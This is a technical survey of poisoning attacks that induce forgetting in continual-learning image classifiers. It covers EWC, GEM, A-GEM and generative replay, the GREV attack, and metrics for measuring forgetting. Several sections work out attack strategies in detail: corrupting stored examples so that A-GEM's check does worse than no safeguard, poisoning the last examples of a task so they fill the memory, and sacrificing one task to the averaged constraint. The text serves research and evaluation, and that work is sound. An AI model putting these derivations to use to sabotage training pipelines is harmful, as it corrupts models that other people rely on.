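# Poisoning the training updates of continual learners to cause forgetting

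## Continual learning, poisoned training data and the measurement of forgetting

Continual learning is the training of one machine-learning model on a sequence of tasks, with the goal of learning later tasks without losing skill at earlier ones. Under ordinary training, a neural network that learns a second task usually loses much of its skill at the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learners (also called lifelong learners) therefore add a safeguard against this loss. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training data to make the resulting model fail. The attacker can corrupt a continual learner's data for a later task, or the data it has kept from an earlier one, so that further training erases a skill it already had.

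### Losses, gradients and why networks forget

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. During training, a loss function scores each prediction, and the loss is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. The gradient of the loss, g, lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training update changes θ to θ − ηg to reduce the loss, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training consists of thousands of these updates, each computed from a small batch of examples. The data affect the parameters only through these gradients, so anyone who controls the data has some control over the parameters.

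The same arithmetic gives the effect of an update on a different task. For a small step, *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) writes the change in a loss as a sum over the parameters of each gradient entry times the change in that parameter. Suppose a toy network has two parameters, the old task's loss has gradient (2, −1), the new task's loss has gradient (−1, 1), and η is 0.1. The update for the new task moves the parameters by (0.1, −0.1), which lowers the new loss by 0.2 and raises the old loss by 0.3. The old loss rises because the inner product of the two gradients is negative (2 × −1 plus −1 × 1, or −3). Whenever that product is negative, a small gradient step on the new task increases the old task's loss.

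Just after training on the old task ends, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, so the first few updates on new data raise that loss only slightly. As the parameters drift further from their old-task values, the loss rises roughly with the square of the drift, and more steeply along some parameters than others. Plain fine-tuning, which just continues training on the new data, does nothing to limit the drift because its loss does not include the old task.

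Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, recount that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that forgetting would be mild, because the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 instead found drastic forgetting after even a little training on new data. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so limited capacity is not the cause. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that a large network has many parameter settings that solve any one task. A solution to the new task therefore probably exists close to the solution for the old one, but ordinary training does nothing to favor it.

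In most experiments a task is a data set with a clear beginning and end, and researchers often build the whole sequence from one collection, such as the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels by a different fixed rule for each task, Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle, and Split MNIST gives each task two of the ten digits. Van de Ven and colleagues also distinguish benchmarks by the information the network receives at test time. In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task's identity along with the image. In domain-incremental learning it does not, but the set of possible answers stays the same. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all the classes seen so far. The setting affects how to interpret a score, because 50% accuracy is chance level when choosing between two digits but far above chance when choosing among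 ten.

In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a small network on 20 rotated-MNIST tasks in turn, with no protection against forgetting. Its final average accuracy across the tasks was 53% after one pass over each task's data, 49% after two and 43% after five. The same network trained on the same data in shuffled order reached 83%, 87% and 89%. When the tasks came in turn, more training on each one lowered the final accuracy because it more thoroughly overwrote what the network had learned from earlier tasks.

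### Three kinds of safeguard

Van de Ven and colleagues identify six families of methods for reducing forgetting. Poisoning research has focused on learners that replay stored or generated examples, or that penalize changes to important parameters.

A learner with an episodic memory stores a few examples from each earlier task. In plain replay, it adds the loss on stored examples to the loss on current ones, which approximates training on a mix of all the tasks, where networks do not forget. It can also use the stored examples to check its updates. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, and the more efficient variant in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) compute a reference gradient on the stored examples and alter any update that points against it. Replay and gradient checks both rely on a few examples to represent an entire task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato store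 only the last examples the learner saw from each task and assume that these represent the rest.

Generative replay replaces stored examples with generated ones. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) pair the network that solves the tasks with a generator, a second network that learns to imitate past inputs. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces images, the old solver labels them, and a new generator and solver train on a mixture of these and the real new data. The solver's loss is r times the loss on real data plus (1 − r) times the loss on generated data, where r sets the weight of the new task. On permuted MNIST, this kept accuracy on earlier tasks nearly intact. Replaying random noise with the old solver's labels did not help at all, so the method works because the generated images resemble the old data. Shin and colleagues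 say that the generator's quality is the only limit on the method. But the generator trains on whatever data the current task supplies, and its errors can pass into every later round of replay.

Regularization-based learners keep no old data in any form. When a task ends, such a learner records the value of each parameter together with an estimate of how much that parameter mattered, and during the next task it minimizes

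new-task loss + λ · Σᵢ Iᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

where θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, aᵢ is its value at the end of the previous task, Iᵢ is its importance, and λ is a constant that the engineer chooses. A parameter with zero importance moves freely. An important one moves only as far as the gain on the new task repays the penalty. A large λ protects old skills at the price of learning new ones poorly, and a small λ does the reverse, a trade-off that the field calls stability against plasticity.

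Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, takes Iᵢ from the Fisher information, a statistic that equals the curvature of the loss near a minimum. The penalty is therefore steepest for the parameters whose drift raises the old loss fastest. (Their formula has λ/2 in place of λ, which matters only when comparing settings between papers.) The method depends on these importance weights. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every parameter the same penalty, the network retained much of the first task but could not learn the second properly. Synaptic Intelligence (SI), from Zenke and colleagues, estimates importance throughout training instead of at the end. For each parameter, it keeps a running total of how much that parameter's movements lowered the loss, then divides the total by the square of the distance the parameter travelled, plus a small constant to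 avoid division by zero. Both methods are still used, and on tasks well beyond digit recognition. *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR* (2025) applies them to speech recognition for children.

How well the penalties work depends a good deal on the test. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated EWC in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. On permuted and rotated MNIST, they confirmed that EWC forgets much less than unprotected training but learns new tasks slightly less well. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's 20-task experiment, with only 1,000 examples per task, EWC ended between 55% and 61% accuracy, a modest gain after one pass and a larger one after five.

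The penalty also resists harmful updates without forbidding them, which matters for attacks. Its pull on a parameter grows with distance from the old value, so the parameter settles where the pull balances the push from the new data. If λI is 5 and the new data push with a steady gradient of 1, the parameter settles 0.1 away from its old value. If the gradient is 3, it settles 0.3 away, and the penalty's quadratic estimate of the harm to the old task is nine times as large.

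### Poisoning and evasion

Most research on attacks against neural networks concerns attacks that leave the network unchanged. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input at test time so that the model misclassifies it, but the model's parameters stay the same and it still classifies the unaltered input correctly. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) ran evasion attacks on continual learners trained on clean data. They report that they could make the learners misclassify any class, from old tasks or new, as a class of the attacker's choosing. The result shows that continual learners are as fragile at test time as other networks, but it is not evidence about forgetting, because the models kept their skills on unaltered images.

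Poisoning acts during training, and its effect lasts. The adversary alters some of the training data, which changes the learned parameters and makes the model err on clean test inputs. An experiment on induced forgetting therefore has to score the model on clean test data. Backdoor attacks fall between this kind of poisoning and attacks that alter test inputs. The adversary poisons the training data so that the model errs only on inputs that carry a particular pattern, the trigger, and accuracy on clean inputs may hardly change. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, treat backdoors as an intermediate case for this reason, and distinguish them from attacks that make a learner fail on a whole earlier task without a trigger.

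Finding a good poison is also a harder mathematical problem than finding a good evasion. An evading attacker holds the parameters fixed and searches for an input with a high loss. A poisoning attacker must choose data so that the learner, by minimizing its own loss on them, reaches parameters that do badly on the target task, which is the earlier task the attacker wants it to forget. Each candidate poison leads to a different course of training, so attackers use approximations, such as considering one update at a time.

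Two techniques from research on evasion recur throughout the work on poisoning. One is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the parameters and shifts every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, so x becomes x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). FGSM takes a single step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it is designed for speed rather than to find the best perturbation.

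Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times at a smaller size, bringing the input back to within ε of the original after each step. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

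Both procedures need only a quantity to increase or decrease and its gradient with respect to the input, so they work unchanged on training data. Liu and Ditzler, for example, run PGD on images that the learner will later train on, with an objective based on the learner's next update rather than the loss on the image. "A PGD attack" can therefore mean either evasion or poisoning, and a reader has to check which images the attack changes.

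The bound ε is the perturbation budget, and its size is meaningful only relative to the scale of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an ImageNet classifier with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, where pixels range from 0 to 1, they used an ε of 0.25. A change of that size is visible, but a person can still read the digit. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

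### What the attacker has

Two attacks that cause equal forgetting can require very different access to the learner and its data. The most demanding requirement is usually access to the learner's parameters, which lets an attacker compute the same gradients as the learner. Another is data from the target task, without which an attacker cannot directly measure which updates would damage that task. An attacker may also be able to read all the data from the current task, which the learner is training on when the poison arrives, or alter some of that data, or only add new examples. An attacker who can mislabel examples can teach the learner wrong answers, whereas a clean-label attacker may change the image but must keep the correct label, which makes the poison harder for a human reviewer to spot. Some attacks need to write to the learner's episodic memory, which in practice implies a break-in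 or an insider. Altering public data can be much easier. Liu and Ditzler cite a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could poison data sets collected from the web for less than 60 US dollars.

Papers use three labels for these conditions. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the model, including its parameters. In a grey-box attack, the adversary knows the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) but not the parameter values. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows neither and has to work with a substitute model or the outputs of the real one. However, authors define these labels differently. Khan and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as someone who sees the model's outputs. Liu and Ditzler's black-box attacker trains a surrogate network on a separate sample from the target task and uses that network to compute the poison. Their white-box attacker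 has the parameters and the data of both tasks, but no access to the importance weights of a regularization-based learner or the generator of a replay-based one.

The labels describe attackers' knowledge of the model but not of the data. Attackers without any access to the network may still hold thousands of examples from the task they want the model to forget. If the data set is private, assuming they have those examples can be less realistic than assuming they have access to the network. A full statement of access also gives the injection rate, which is the share of the data that the attacker has poisoned, and specifies which data the rate refers to, because one percent may be hundreds of images in the current task but only one in an episodic memory.

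### Counting what is lost

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the bookkeeping that later work on forgetting relies on. After the learner finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on every task and enters the results in a table, the accuracy matrix, in which R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j just after training on task i. With T tasks in all, average accuracy summarizes the last row:

ACC = [R(T, 1) + R(T, 2) + … + R(T, T)] / T

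Backward transfer (BWT) compares the last row with the accuracy that each task had when the learner first learned it:

BWT = the average of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over the earlier tasks, i = 1 to T − 1

A negative BWT means that the learner forgot some of what it had learned on earlier tasks, and its magnitude measures how much. A positive BWT means that training on later tasks improved performance on earlier ones. The formula excludes the final task because no training follows it.

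An invented example illustrates the metrics. A learner trains on three tasks in turn and scores 95%, 93% and 92% on them when it first learns each. The experimenter then repeats the training on task 3 twice from the same starting point, once with random noise added to the images and once with an attacker's perturbation of the same budget.

| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | ACC | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
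| When first learned, clean run | 95 | 93 | 92 | | |
| At the end, clean run | 90 | 91 | 92 | 91.0 | −3.5 |
| At the end, noise in task 3 | 88 | 89 | 91 | 89.3 | −5.5 |
| At the end, poison in task 3 | 70 | 85 | 90 | 81.7 | −16.5 |

For the clean run, BWT is the average of 90 − 95 and 91 − 93, or −3.5 points. With noise it is the average of −7 and −4, or −5.5, and with poison it is the average of −25 and −8, or −16.5. The attack accounts for 13 of the poisoned learner's 16.5 points of forgetting when the baseline is the clean run, and 11 when it is the noise control.

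Comparing an attacked run with a clean one accounts for the forgetting that would have happened anyway, which varies greatly between learners. On the first of five rotated-MNIST tasks, Liu and Ditzler's unattacked learners finished at 63% with EWC and 93% with generative replay. A low final score on an old task therefore doesn't by itself indicate an attack. Liu and Ditzler report a margin of more than three points either way on the EWC figure, so a difference of a point or two between single runs could easily be chance.

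Noise controls separate the effect of a perturbation's direction from the effect of its size. Any change to the training images makes the current task somewhat different and may disturb old skills a little, so an attack should be judged by how much more forgetting it causes than random noise of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that a gradient-based perturbation lines up thousands of tiny changes so that their effects add, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel. In a linear model with equally strong weights on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the aligned perturbation has about 28 times (the square root of 784) the typical effect of random signs at the same ε. If a published attack causes barely more forgetting than its noise control, the attacker's calculations have added little. Liu and Ditzler's accuracy tables compare their attack with clean data and with mislabelled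 data, but not with noise.

For a stricter comparison, the learner can be trained on ordinary adversarial images, which are perturbed with FGSM or PGD to raise the loss on the current task and keep their correct labels. These images are hard to learn from and produce large, unusual gradients, but they are not designed to harm earlier tasks. If an attack causes more forgetting than this baseline, the excess is attributable to its targeting of earlier tasks and not to the general difficulty of adversarial images.

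At the other end of the scale, the attacker takes real examples from the target task, gives them wrong labels and mixes them into the current task's data, so that the learner trains directly on wrong answers. This attack requires old data and control of labels, and it is comparatively easy to detect. The difference in damage between it and a clean-label attack measures how much damage the attacker gives up to need less access or be harder to detect.

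Finally, unprotected fine-tuning shows how much the same network forgets on the same clean tasks without its safeguard. A poisoned learner that forgets this much has lost the whole benefit of its safeguard. If it forgets more, the poison is doing damage that an ordinary new task would not do. If the network forgets just as much on clean tasks with the safeguard as without it, the safeguard never worked, so the attack cannot have defeated it.

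BWT is an average over earlier tasks, so a large loss on one of them may barely change it. In the worked example, task 1 loses 20 points against the clean run, but BWT falls by only 13 because task 2 loses less. In a sequence of 20 tasks, an attack that took 20 points from one earlier task and left the others unchanged would lower BWT by about one point. A paper on an attack that targets a single task therefore has to report that task's own accuracy.

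An evaluation must also report accuracy on the current task, which BWT omits. A frozen model learns nothing but has a BWT of zero, so a defence could appear to succeed just by blocking every update. Current-task accuracy also affects whether an attack is noticed. The poison in the example lowers accuracy on task 3 by only two points, which an engineer might put down to chance. If accuracy on task 3 had fallen to 40%, the engineer would have inspected the data or discarded the run, whatever had happened to task 1.

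BWT can mislead when it is reported alone. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results after one pass over the rotated digits, the unprotected network had a BWT of −8 points and EWC had −19, so EWC appeared to more than double the forgetting. Yet EWC's final average accuracy was slightly higher, 55% against 53%. These numbers imply that accuracy on the tasks when first learned averaged about 73% under EWC and about 61% without protection, so EWC had more accuracy to lose. Poison spread over several tasks can also make BWT misleading. If it cuts accuracy on task 2 from 93% to 80% when the task is first learned, and the learner finishes at 79%, BWT records one point of forgetting on a task that a clean run would have left at 91%.

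## 2017–2020: gradient constraints and the corruption of stored examples

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) and A-GEM, a variant that needs less computation, compare every update with gradients from stored examples and alter any update that appears to harm an earlier task. An attacker who can rewrite the stored examples can therefore make the learner accept harmful updates. Even when the memory is clean, the comparison can miss some harmful updates, which an attacker could cause through the current task's data.

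### One constraint for each earlier task

At each training step, GEM computes the gradient g of the loss on the current batch. For each earlier task k it also computes a reference gradient gₖ, the gradient of the loss on that task's stored examples. If g · gₖ is negative, a small step along −g would raise the loss on those examples. When no product is negative, GEM uses g unchanged. Otherwise it replaces g with the closest vector g̃ that satisfies every constraint:

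minimize ½ |g̃ − g|² subject to g̃ · gₖ ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Solving it directly would mean choosing a value for every parameter, and the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has 1,109,240 of them. They instead solve an equivalent problem, called the dual, which has one unknown per earlier task. Its solution gives

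g̃ = g + Σₖ vₖgₖ, with every vₖ ≥ 0

GEM thus adds just enough of the old tasks' gradients to keep the losses on stored examples from rising. In practice, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato add a constant γ to each vₖ, which biases the update toward lowering the old losses. A γ of 0.5 worked best on all three of their benchmarks.

On the sequence of 20 rotated-MNIST tasks, where the unprotected network ended at 53%, GEM reached an average accuracy of 86% after one pass, with a BWT of +5 points. Its memory held 5,120 examples, or 256 per task, which was about a quarter of each task's 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-100, cutting the memory from 5,120 examples to 200 lowered GEM's final accuracy from 65.4% to 48.7%.

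Lopez-Paz and Ranzato assume that the memory is representative and that the loss is close to linear over the length of a step. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) therefore describes it as a conjecture that an update that agrees with the reference gradient is unlikely to raise the old loss.

### One averaged constraint

GEM needs a gradient for every earlier task at every step, so its cost grows with the length of the sequence. A-GEM draws one random batch from the combined memory of all earlier tasks and computes a single reference gradient r. The update rule is then short enough to work by hand:

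- if g · r ≥ 0, use g;
- if g · r < 0, use g̃ = g − (g · r / r · r) r.

The subtraction removes the part of g that points against r. The remainder is at right angles to r, so to first order it leaves the average loss on the sampled examples unchanged.

*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* reports training times of 477 seconds for A-GEM and 3,442 for GEM on Permuted MNIST, and 449 against 5,238 on Split CIFAR, which divides CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes. These are speedups of about 7 and 12 times, although the paper's text puts the figure at about 100. The experiments used three tasks for tuning and the other 17 for a single pass of training, with these results:

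| Final average accuracy (%) | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 47.9 | 42.9 |
| EWC | 68.3 | 42.4 |
| GEM | 89.5 | 61.2 |
| A-GEM | 89.1 | 62.3 |
| All tasks mixed together | 95.3 | 68.3 |

A-GEM's constraint raises accuracy by 41 points on Permuted MNIST and 19 on Split CIFAR. An attack on the memory that lowered accuracy by more than this would leave the learner less accurate than one trained without the constraint.

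### Gradient reversion

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked A-GEM's stored examples in *Attacking Lifelong Learning Models with Gradient Reversion*. They first perturbed the examples with the two standard evasion methods, FGSM and PGD. A-GEM kept what they call strong continual learning ability, and label smoothing reduced the remaining damage. Label smoothing trains a network to give the right class a probability slightly below 100%, for example 95%, with the rest spread over the other classes.

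Guo and colleagues presume that FGSM and PGD did little because they were designed for ordinary supervised learning. They propose gradient reversion (GREV), an attack built for A-GEM, and report that it does more damage. These findings come from the paper's abstract, which omits accuracy figures, the objective that GREV optimizes, the perturbation budget and the injection rate. The abstract is therefore enough to rank the attacks, but not to estimate how much of A-GEM's 41-point advantage GREV destroys.

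The paper's publication status is also unclear. The ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists it under the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations, but the 2023 preprint *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* cites it without a venue.

The attack requires write access to the episodic memory. FGSM and PGD also need gradients, which an attacker gets most easily from the learner's parameters. Someone with that much access could often sabotage the model more directly. The attack is more realistic if the memory is kept in a separate, less protected store, or if outsiders supplied the examples in it.

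### What a corrupted reference gradient does

The first-order derivation below uses only the projection rule to show how much harm a corrupted memory could do. It does not describe GREV's objective.

Let r be the true gradient of the old task's loss and c the reference gradient computed from the corrupted memory. With learning rate η, the learner moves its parameters by −ηg̃, so to first order the old loss changes by −η r · g̃. The figures below are this change divided by η.

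If g = (1, 0) and r = (−0.6, 0.8), their inner product is −0.6, so an unprotected learner's old loss would rise by 0.6. With a clean memory, A-GEM adds 0.6r to g and obtains (0.64, 0.48). This update's inner product with r is zero, so the old loss does not change.

If the attacker reverses the reference exactly, so that c = (0.6, −0.8), then g · c is +0.6 and A-GEM uses g unchanged. The old loss rises by 0.6, as it would in unprotected training.

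Choosing c along −(g/|g| + r/|r|) does more harm. Here c is (−0.4, −0.8), which points against both g and r. Because g · c is −0.4, A-GEM projects g, and the update becomes (0.8, −0.4). The old loss rises by 0.8, a third more than with no constraint.

In general, whenever g · c is negative, the change in the old loss is

−g · r + (g · c)(r · c) / (c · c)

The first term is the change without a safeguard. The second is positive whenever c has a negative inner product with r as well as with g, so any such reference makes A-GEM worse than unprotected training for that step. The attacker doesn't need to find the single worst direction. At that direction the old loss rises by

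(|g||r| − g · r) / 2

which is the most that any corrupted reference can achieve in one step, to first order.

The length of c does not affect A-GEM's update, because doubling it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the second term by four. An attack that makes the memory's gradient larger without changing its direction therefore does not change the update.

The damage depends on the angle between g and r. For vectors of length 1, the change in the old loss per unit step is:

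| Angle between g and r | No constraint | Clean memory | Reversed reference | Worst reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 127° (the example) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 60° the new task's gradient would lower the old task's loss, but the worst reference makes the update raise it. Exact reversal only cancels the decrease, but the effect adds up over many steps. Suppose half of the updates would raise the old loss by 0.6 and half would lower it by 0.6, so that they cancel without a constraint. With a clean memory, A-GEM blocks the increases and keeps the decreases, and the old loss falls by an average of 0.3 per step. With a reversed reference it does the opposite, and the old loss rises by an average of 0.3 per step. Even exact reversal can therefore do worse than unprotected training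 over a run, although it never does worse on a single harmful step.

An attacker needs the model and examples from the old task to reverse r. To find the worst direction, the attacker must also know or predict g, the gradient of the current batch.

Accuracy on the current task may not reveal the attack, because the attacked learner in the example picks up the new task faster than the protected one. Progress on the new task is proportional to g · g̃, which is 0.64 with a clean memory, 0.8 with the worst reference and 1 with a reversed one. At 60°, however, the worst reference cuts progress from 1 to 0.25, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would use it only on steps where the tasks already conflict.

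### Why a real attacker may fall short

The bound assumes that the attacker can set c to any direction at every step, but real attackers can only change pixels, each by at most ε. The Permuted MNIST network in the A-GEM experiments has two hidden layers of 256 units and about 269,000 parameters. A reference batch of 256 digits contains about 201,000 pixel values, so even without the ε limit, the attacker would have fewer values to adjust than the gradient has entries.

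On Permuted MNIST, the attacker does not know which stored examples A-GEM samples for each reference batch. The memory holds 250 examples per task, or 4,000 when the last of the 17 tasks begins, and each batch draws 256 of them. This uncertainty disappears on Split CIFAR, where the memory holds 65 examples per task and the batch size of 1,300 is large enough to include the whole memory.

The model's parameters also change slightly with each update. Training on one MNIST task takes about 5,500 updates, each with its own g, so poison that an attacker writes once has to work for all of them. An attacker who can rewrite the memory between updates avoids this problem but needs continuous access.

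Correct labels also limit the attacker, which may explain why FGSM and PGD did so little. In a linear model that separates two classes by the score w · x and gives class 1 the probability p, the gradient of the loss on an image x with label y (0 or 1) is (p − y)x. If the label is 1, p − 1 is negative however the attacker alters the image, so the altered image's gradient can point against the original one only if the two images have a negative inner product. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 allows a perturbation of length 7 at most, while a typical digit has a length of about 9, so this can't normally happen. The perturbation raises the loss and lengthens the gradient, but the gradient still points broadly the right way. In a deep network, the gradient's direction depends on the image in a more complicated way, which leaves room for an attack like GREV that targets the reference gradient.

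A wrong label removes this limit. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, flipping the label changes the factor from −0.01 to 0.99. The example's gradient reverses exactly and becomes 99 times as long. A-GEM averages over examples before it projects, so among otherwise similar examples, one wrong label in a hundred would cancel the average gradient, and a few more would reverse it.

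Plain replay would partly correct the problem, because the learner would train on the mislabelled example until its gradient shrank, but it would also learn the wrong answer. A-GEM never trains on its memory, so the example can keep its large gradient for the whole task. However, anyone who checks the memory can easily find a mislabelled image with an unusually high loss. A test of GREV therefore needs both label flipping in the memory and random noise of the same budget as baselines.

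### The same corruption in other learners

GEM limits how far the damage spreads because it enforces a separate constraint for each earlier task. If an attacker corrupts only the target task's stored examples, the update still cannot, to first order, raise the losses on the other tasks' examples. The corrupted constraint may conflict with the others and slow the learning of the new task. In A-GEM, the corrupted examples enter the single average that protects every task. GEM's constant γ, however, makes the length of a corrupted gradient matter again, because it adds a fixed multiple of each reference gradient to the update.

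Hess and colleagues review another group of methods, which keep updates orthogonal to directions that mattered for old tasks. Some store gradient directions, and others derive the protected directions from the inputs to each layer. These methods remove an update's component along a protected direction whatever its sign, so reversing that direction has no effect. The worst direction in the derivation above would still work against them, because A-GEM's projection is the same operation in that case. To plant it, an attacker would have to corrupt the data or the stored directions before the learner uses them.

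Two of the researchers behind GREV also led work on improving A-GEM. In *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) write each update as a weighted sum α₁g + α₂r. The paper criticizes GEM and A-GEM for always setting α₁ to 1, regardless of how well the network is doing on either task. One alternative, MEGA-I, sets α₂ to the ratio of the memory loss to the current loss. Once the current loss falls below a threshold, MEGA-I drops g and follows r alone. Another, MEGA-II, rotates g by an angle that depends on the same two losses. MEGA-II reached 91.2% on Permuted MNIST and 66.1% on Split CIFAR, against 89.1% and 62.3% for A-GEM in the earlier experiments.

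These rules give the memory, corrupted or not, more influence on training. Under MEGA-I, an attacker who raises the loss on stored images also raises the weight of their gradient. If the reference gradient r is reversed when the learner follows it alone, each update directly increases the loss on old tasks. FGSM and PGD are good at raising losses, so they might harm MEGA-I more than Guo and colleagues found they harmed A-GEM.

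### Attacks through the current task

Most attackers cannot write to the memory, but they may still supply some of the data from which the learner computes g. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* that ordinary training on a new task is already an implicit adversarial attack on knowledge of the old one, which would give these attackers an advantage from the start. When the memory is clean, the constraint blocks the most obvious harmful gradients, so the attacker needs a harmful gradient that still passes the check.

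That can happen when the stored examples don't represent the old task well. Suppose they give a reference gradient of (−0.6, 0.8, 0), but the gradient over the whole old task is (−0.6, 0.8, 0.5). A poisoned batch with gradient (0, 0, −1) has an inner product of zero with the reference, so the learner accepts it, and the old task's loss rises by 0.5 per unit step. To find such a direction, the attacker needs information about the old task that the memory lacks, which usually means having more of the task's data.

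The A-GEM experiments show how large this gap is on clean data. On Permuted MNIST, A-GEM's final accuracy was 99.3% on the stored examples and 89.1% on test images. Some of that difference is the usual gap between training and test accuracy, but forgetting also differed. The worst-affected task lost 0.8 points on its stored examples and 13 on its test images. The constraint worked almost exactly as intended on the memory, but the learner still forgot, and monitoring only the memory would have missed this.

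Step size is another weakness, because the guarantee is only first-order and can fail for steps of finite length. At the end of training on the old task, r is close to zero and gives little information about which directions would raise the old loss. Suppose r is exactly zero, so that every g passes the check, and the old loss has a curvature of 10 along some direction. A step of length 0.1 along that direction raises the old loss by 0.05 (half of 10 × 0.1²), and a step of length 0.3 raises it by 0.45, so an attacker who triples the length of g does nine times the damage. Changing only the length of a corrupted reference has no effect on A-GEM.

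After such a step r is no longer zero, and the check blocks further movement in the same direction but does not reverse the movement that has already happened. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's original constraint keeps each old loss at or below its value at the end of the preceding task, but their gradient check tests only the change from the current parameters. They reason that the learner need not store the earlier value if no single step raises the loss. If a few steps do raise it, the learner has no record of the level it should return to. GEM's constant γ can undo some of the increase, because it pushes the update toward lowering the old losses, but A-GEM's rule has no such term.

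Forgetting just after a change of task also happens without an attacker. Hess and colleagues trained a network on five tasks and replayed all the data from earlier tasks, the best case for replay. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task began, then recovered, an effect called the stability gap. Adding GEM's projection to replay gave no clear and consistent benefit. A test of an attack therefore has to compare poisoned and clean runs at the same step. Otherwise, someone measuring accuracy soon after the switch could mistake an ordinary temporary drop for damage from the poison.

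### How current data become stored data

When a task ends, the learner stores some of its examples in memory, so an attacker who poisoned those examples corrupts the memory without needing direct access to it. During later tasks, the learner uses the poisoned examples to compute the reference gradient that is supposed to protect the earlier task.

How much data an attacker must poison to corrupt the memory depends on how the method chooses which examples to store. A-GEM chooses them uniformly at random, so the poisoned share of the memory matches, on average, the poisoned share of the data. If an attacker poisons 600 of the 60,000 images in a Permuted MNIST task, or 1%, then an average of 2.5 of the 250 stored examples are poisoned. GEM stores the last examples it saw. In the smallest memory that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried on CIFAR-100, it stores ten of the 2,500 training examples from each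 of the 20 tasks. An attacker who controls the last ten examples of a task can therefore poison all of its memory with 0.4% of its data. If GEM stored 256 examples per task, the attacker would need to control the last 256, or about 10% of the data.

This attack requires control over the order of the data, or at least some knowledge of when the task will end. Random selection removes that advantage with almost no drawback. The attacker can still place poison in proportion to the injection rate, and the label-flipping calculation above suggests that a small share of examples with very large gradients could be enough. Limiting the length of each example's gradient before averaging would weaken that effect.

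### Sacrificing one task to the average

A-GEM constrains only the average gradient over earlier tasks, so it can accept an update that raises the loss on one of them, even with good stored examples and a small step. Suppose two earlier tasks have gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the new gradient is (1, 0). The average of the two old gradients is (0.25, 0.25), whose inner product with the new gradient is +0.25, so A-GEM accepts the update. The first task's loss falls by 1 per unit step, while the second's rises by 0.5.

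GEM checks the tasks separately and finds the conflict with the second. Its update is (0.5, 0.5), which lowers the first task's loss by 0.5 and leaves the second's unchanged. The average old loss falls by 0.25 under both methods. A-GEM makes twice as much progress on the new task but increases the second task's loss.

An attacker with a single target task could exploit the averaged check by supplying data that harm the target but slightly help the other tasks. This gets easier as the number of earlier tasks grows. With 19 earlier tasks, an increase of 1 in the target's loss passes the check if the loss on each of the other 18 falls by 1/18. If accuracy followed the losses, BWT would not fall.

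*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* acknowledges the trade-off and measures it on clean data. On Split CIFAR, the worst-affected task lost 5 points on its stored examples under GEM and 15 under A-GEM, but on test images it lost 14 and 15. GEM's separate constraints protect each task much better on the stored examples, but nearly all of that advantage disappears on new images. Switching from A-GEM to GEM would fix the weakness caused by averaging across tasks, but not the larger problem that the memory doesn't represent the task.

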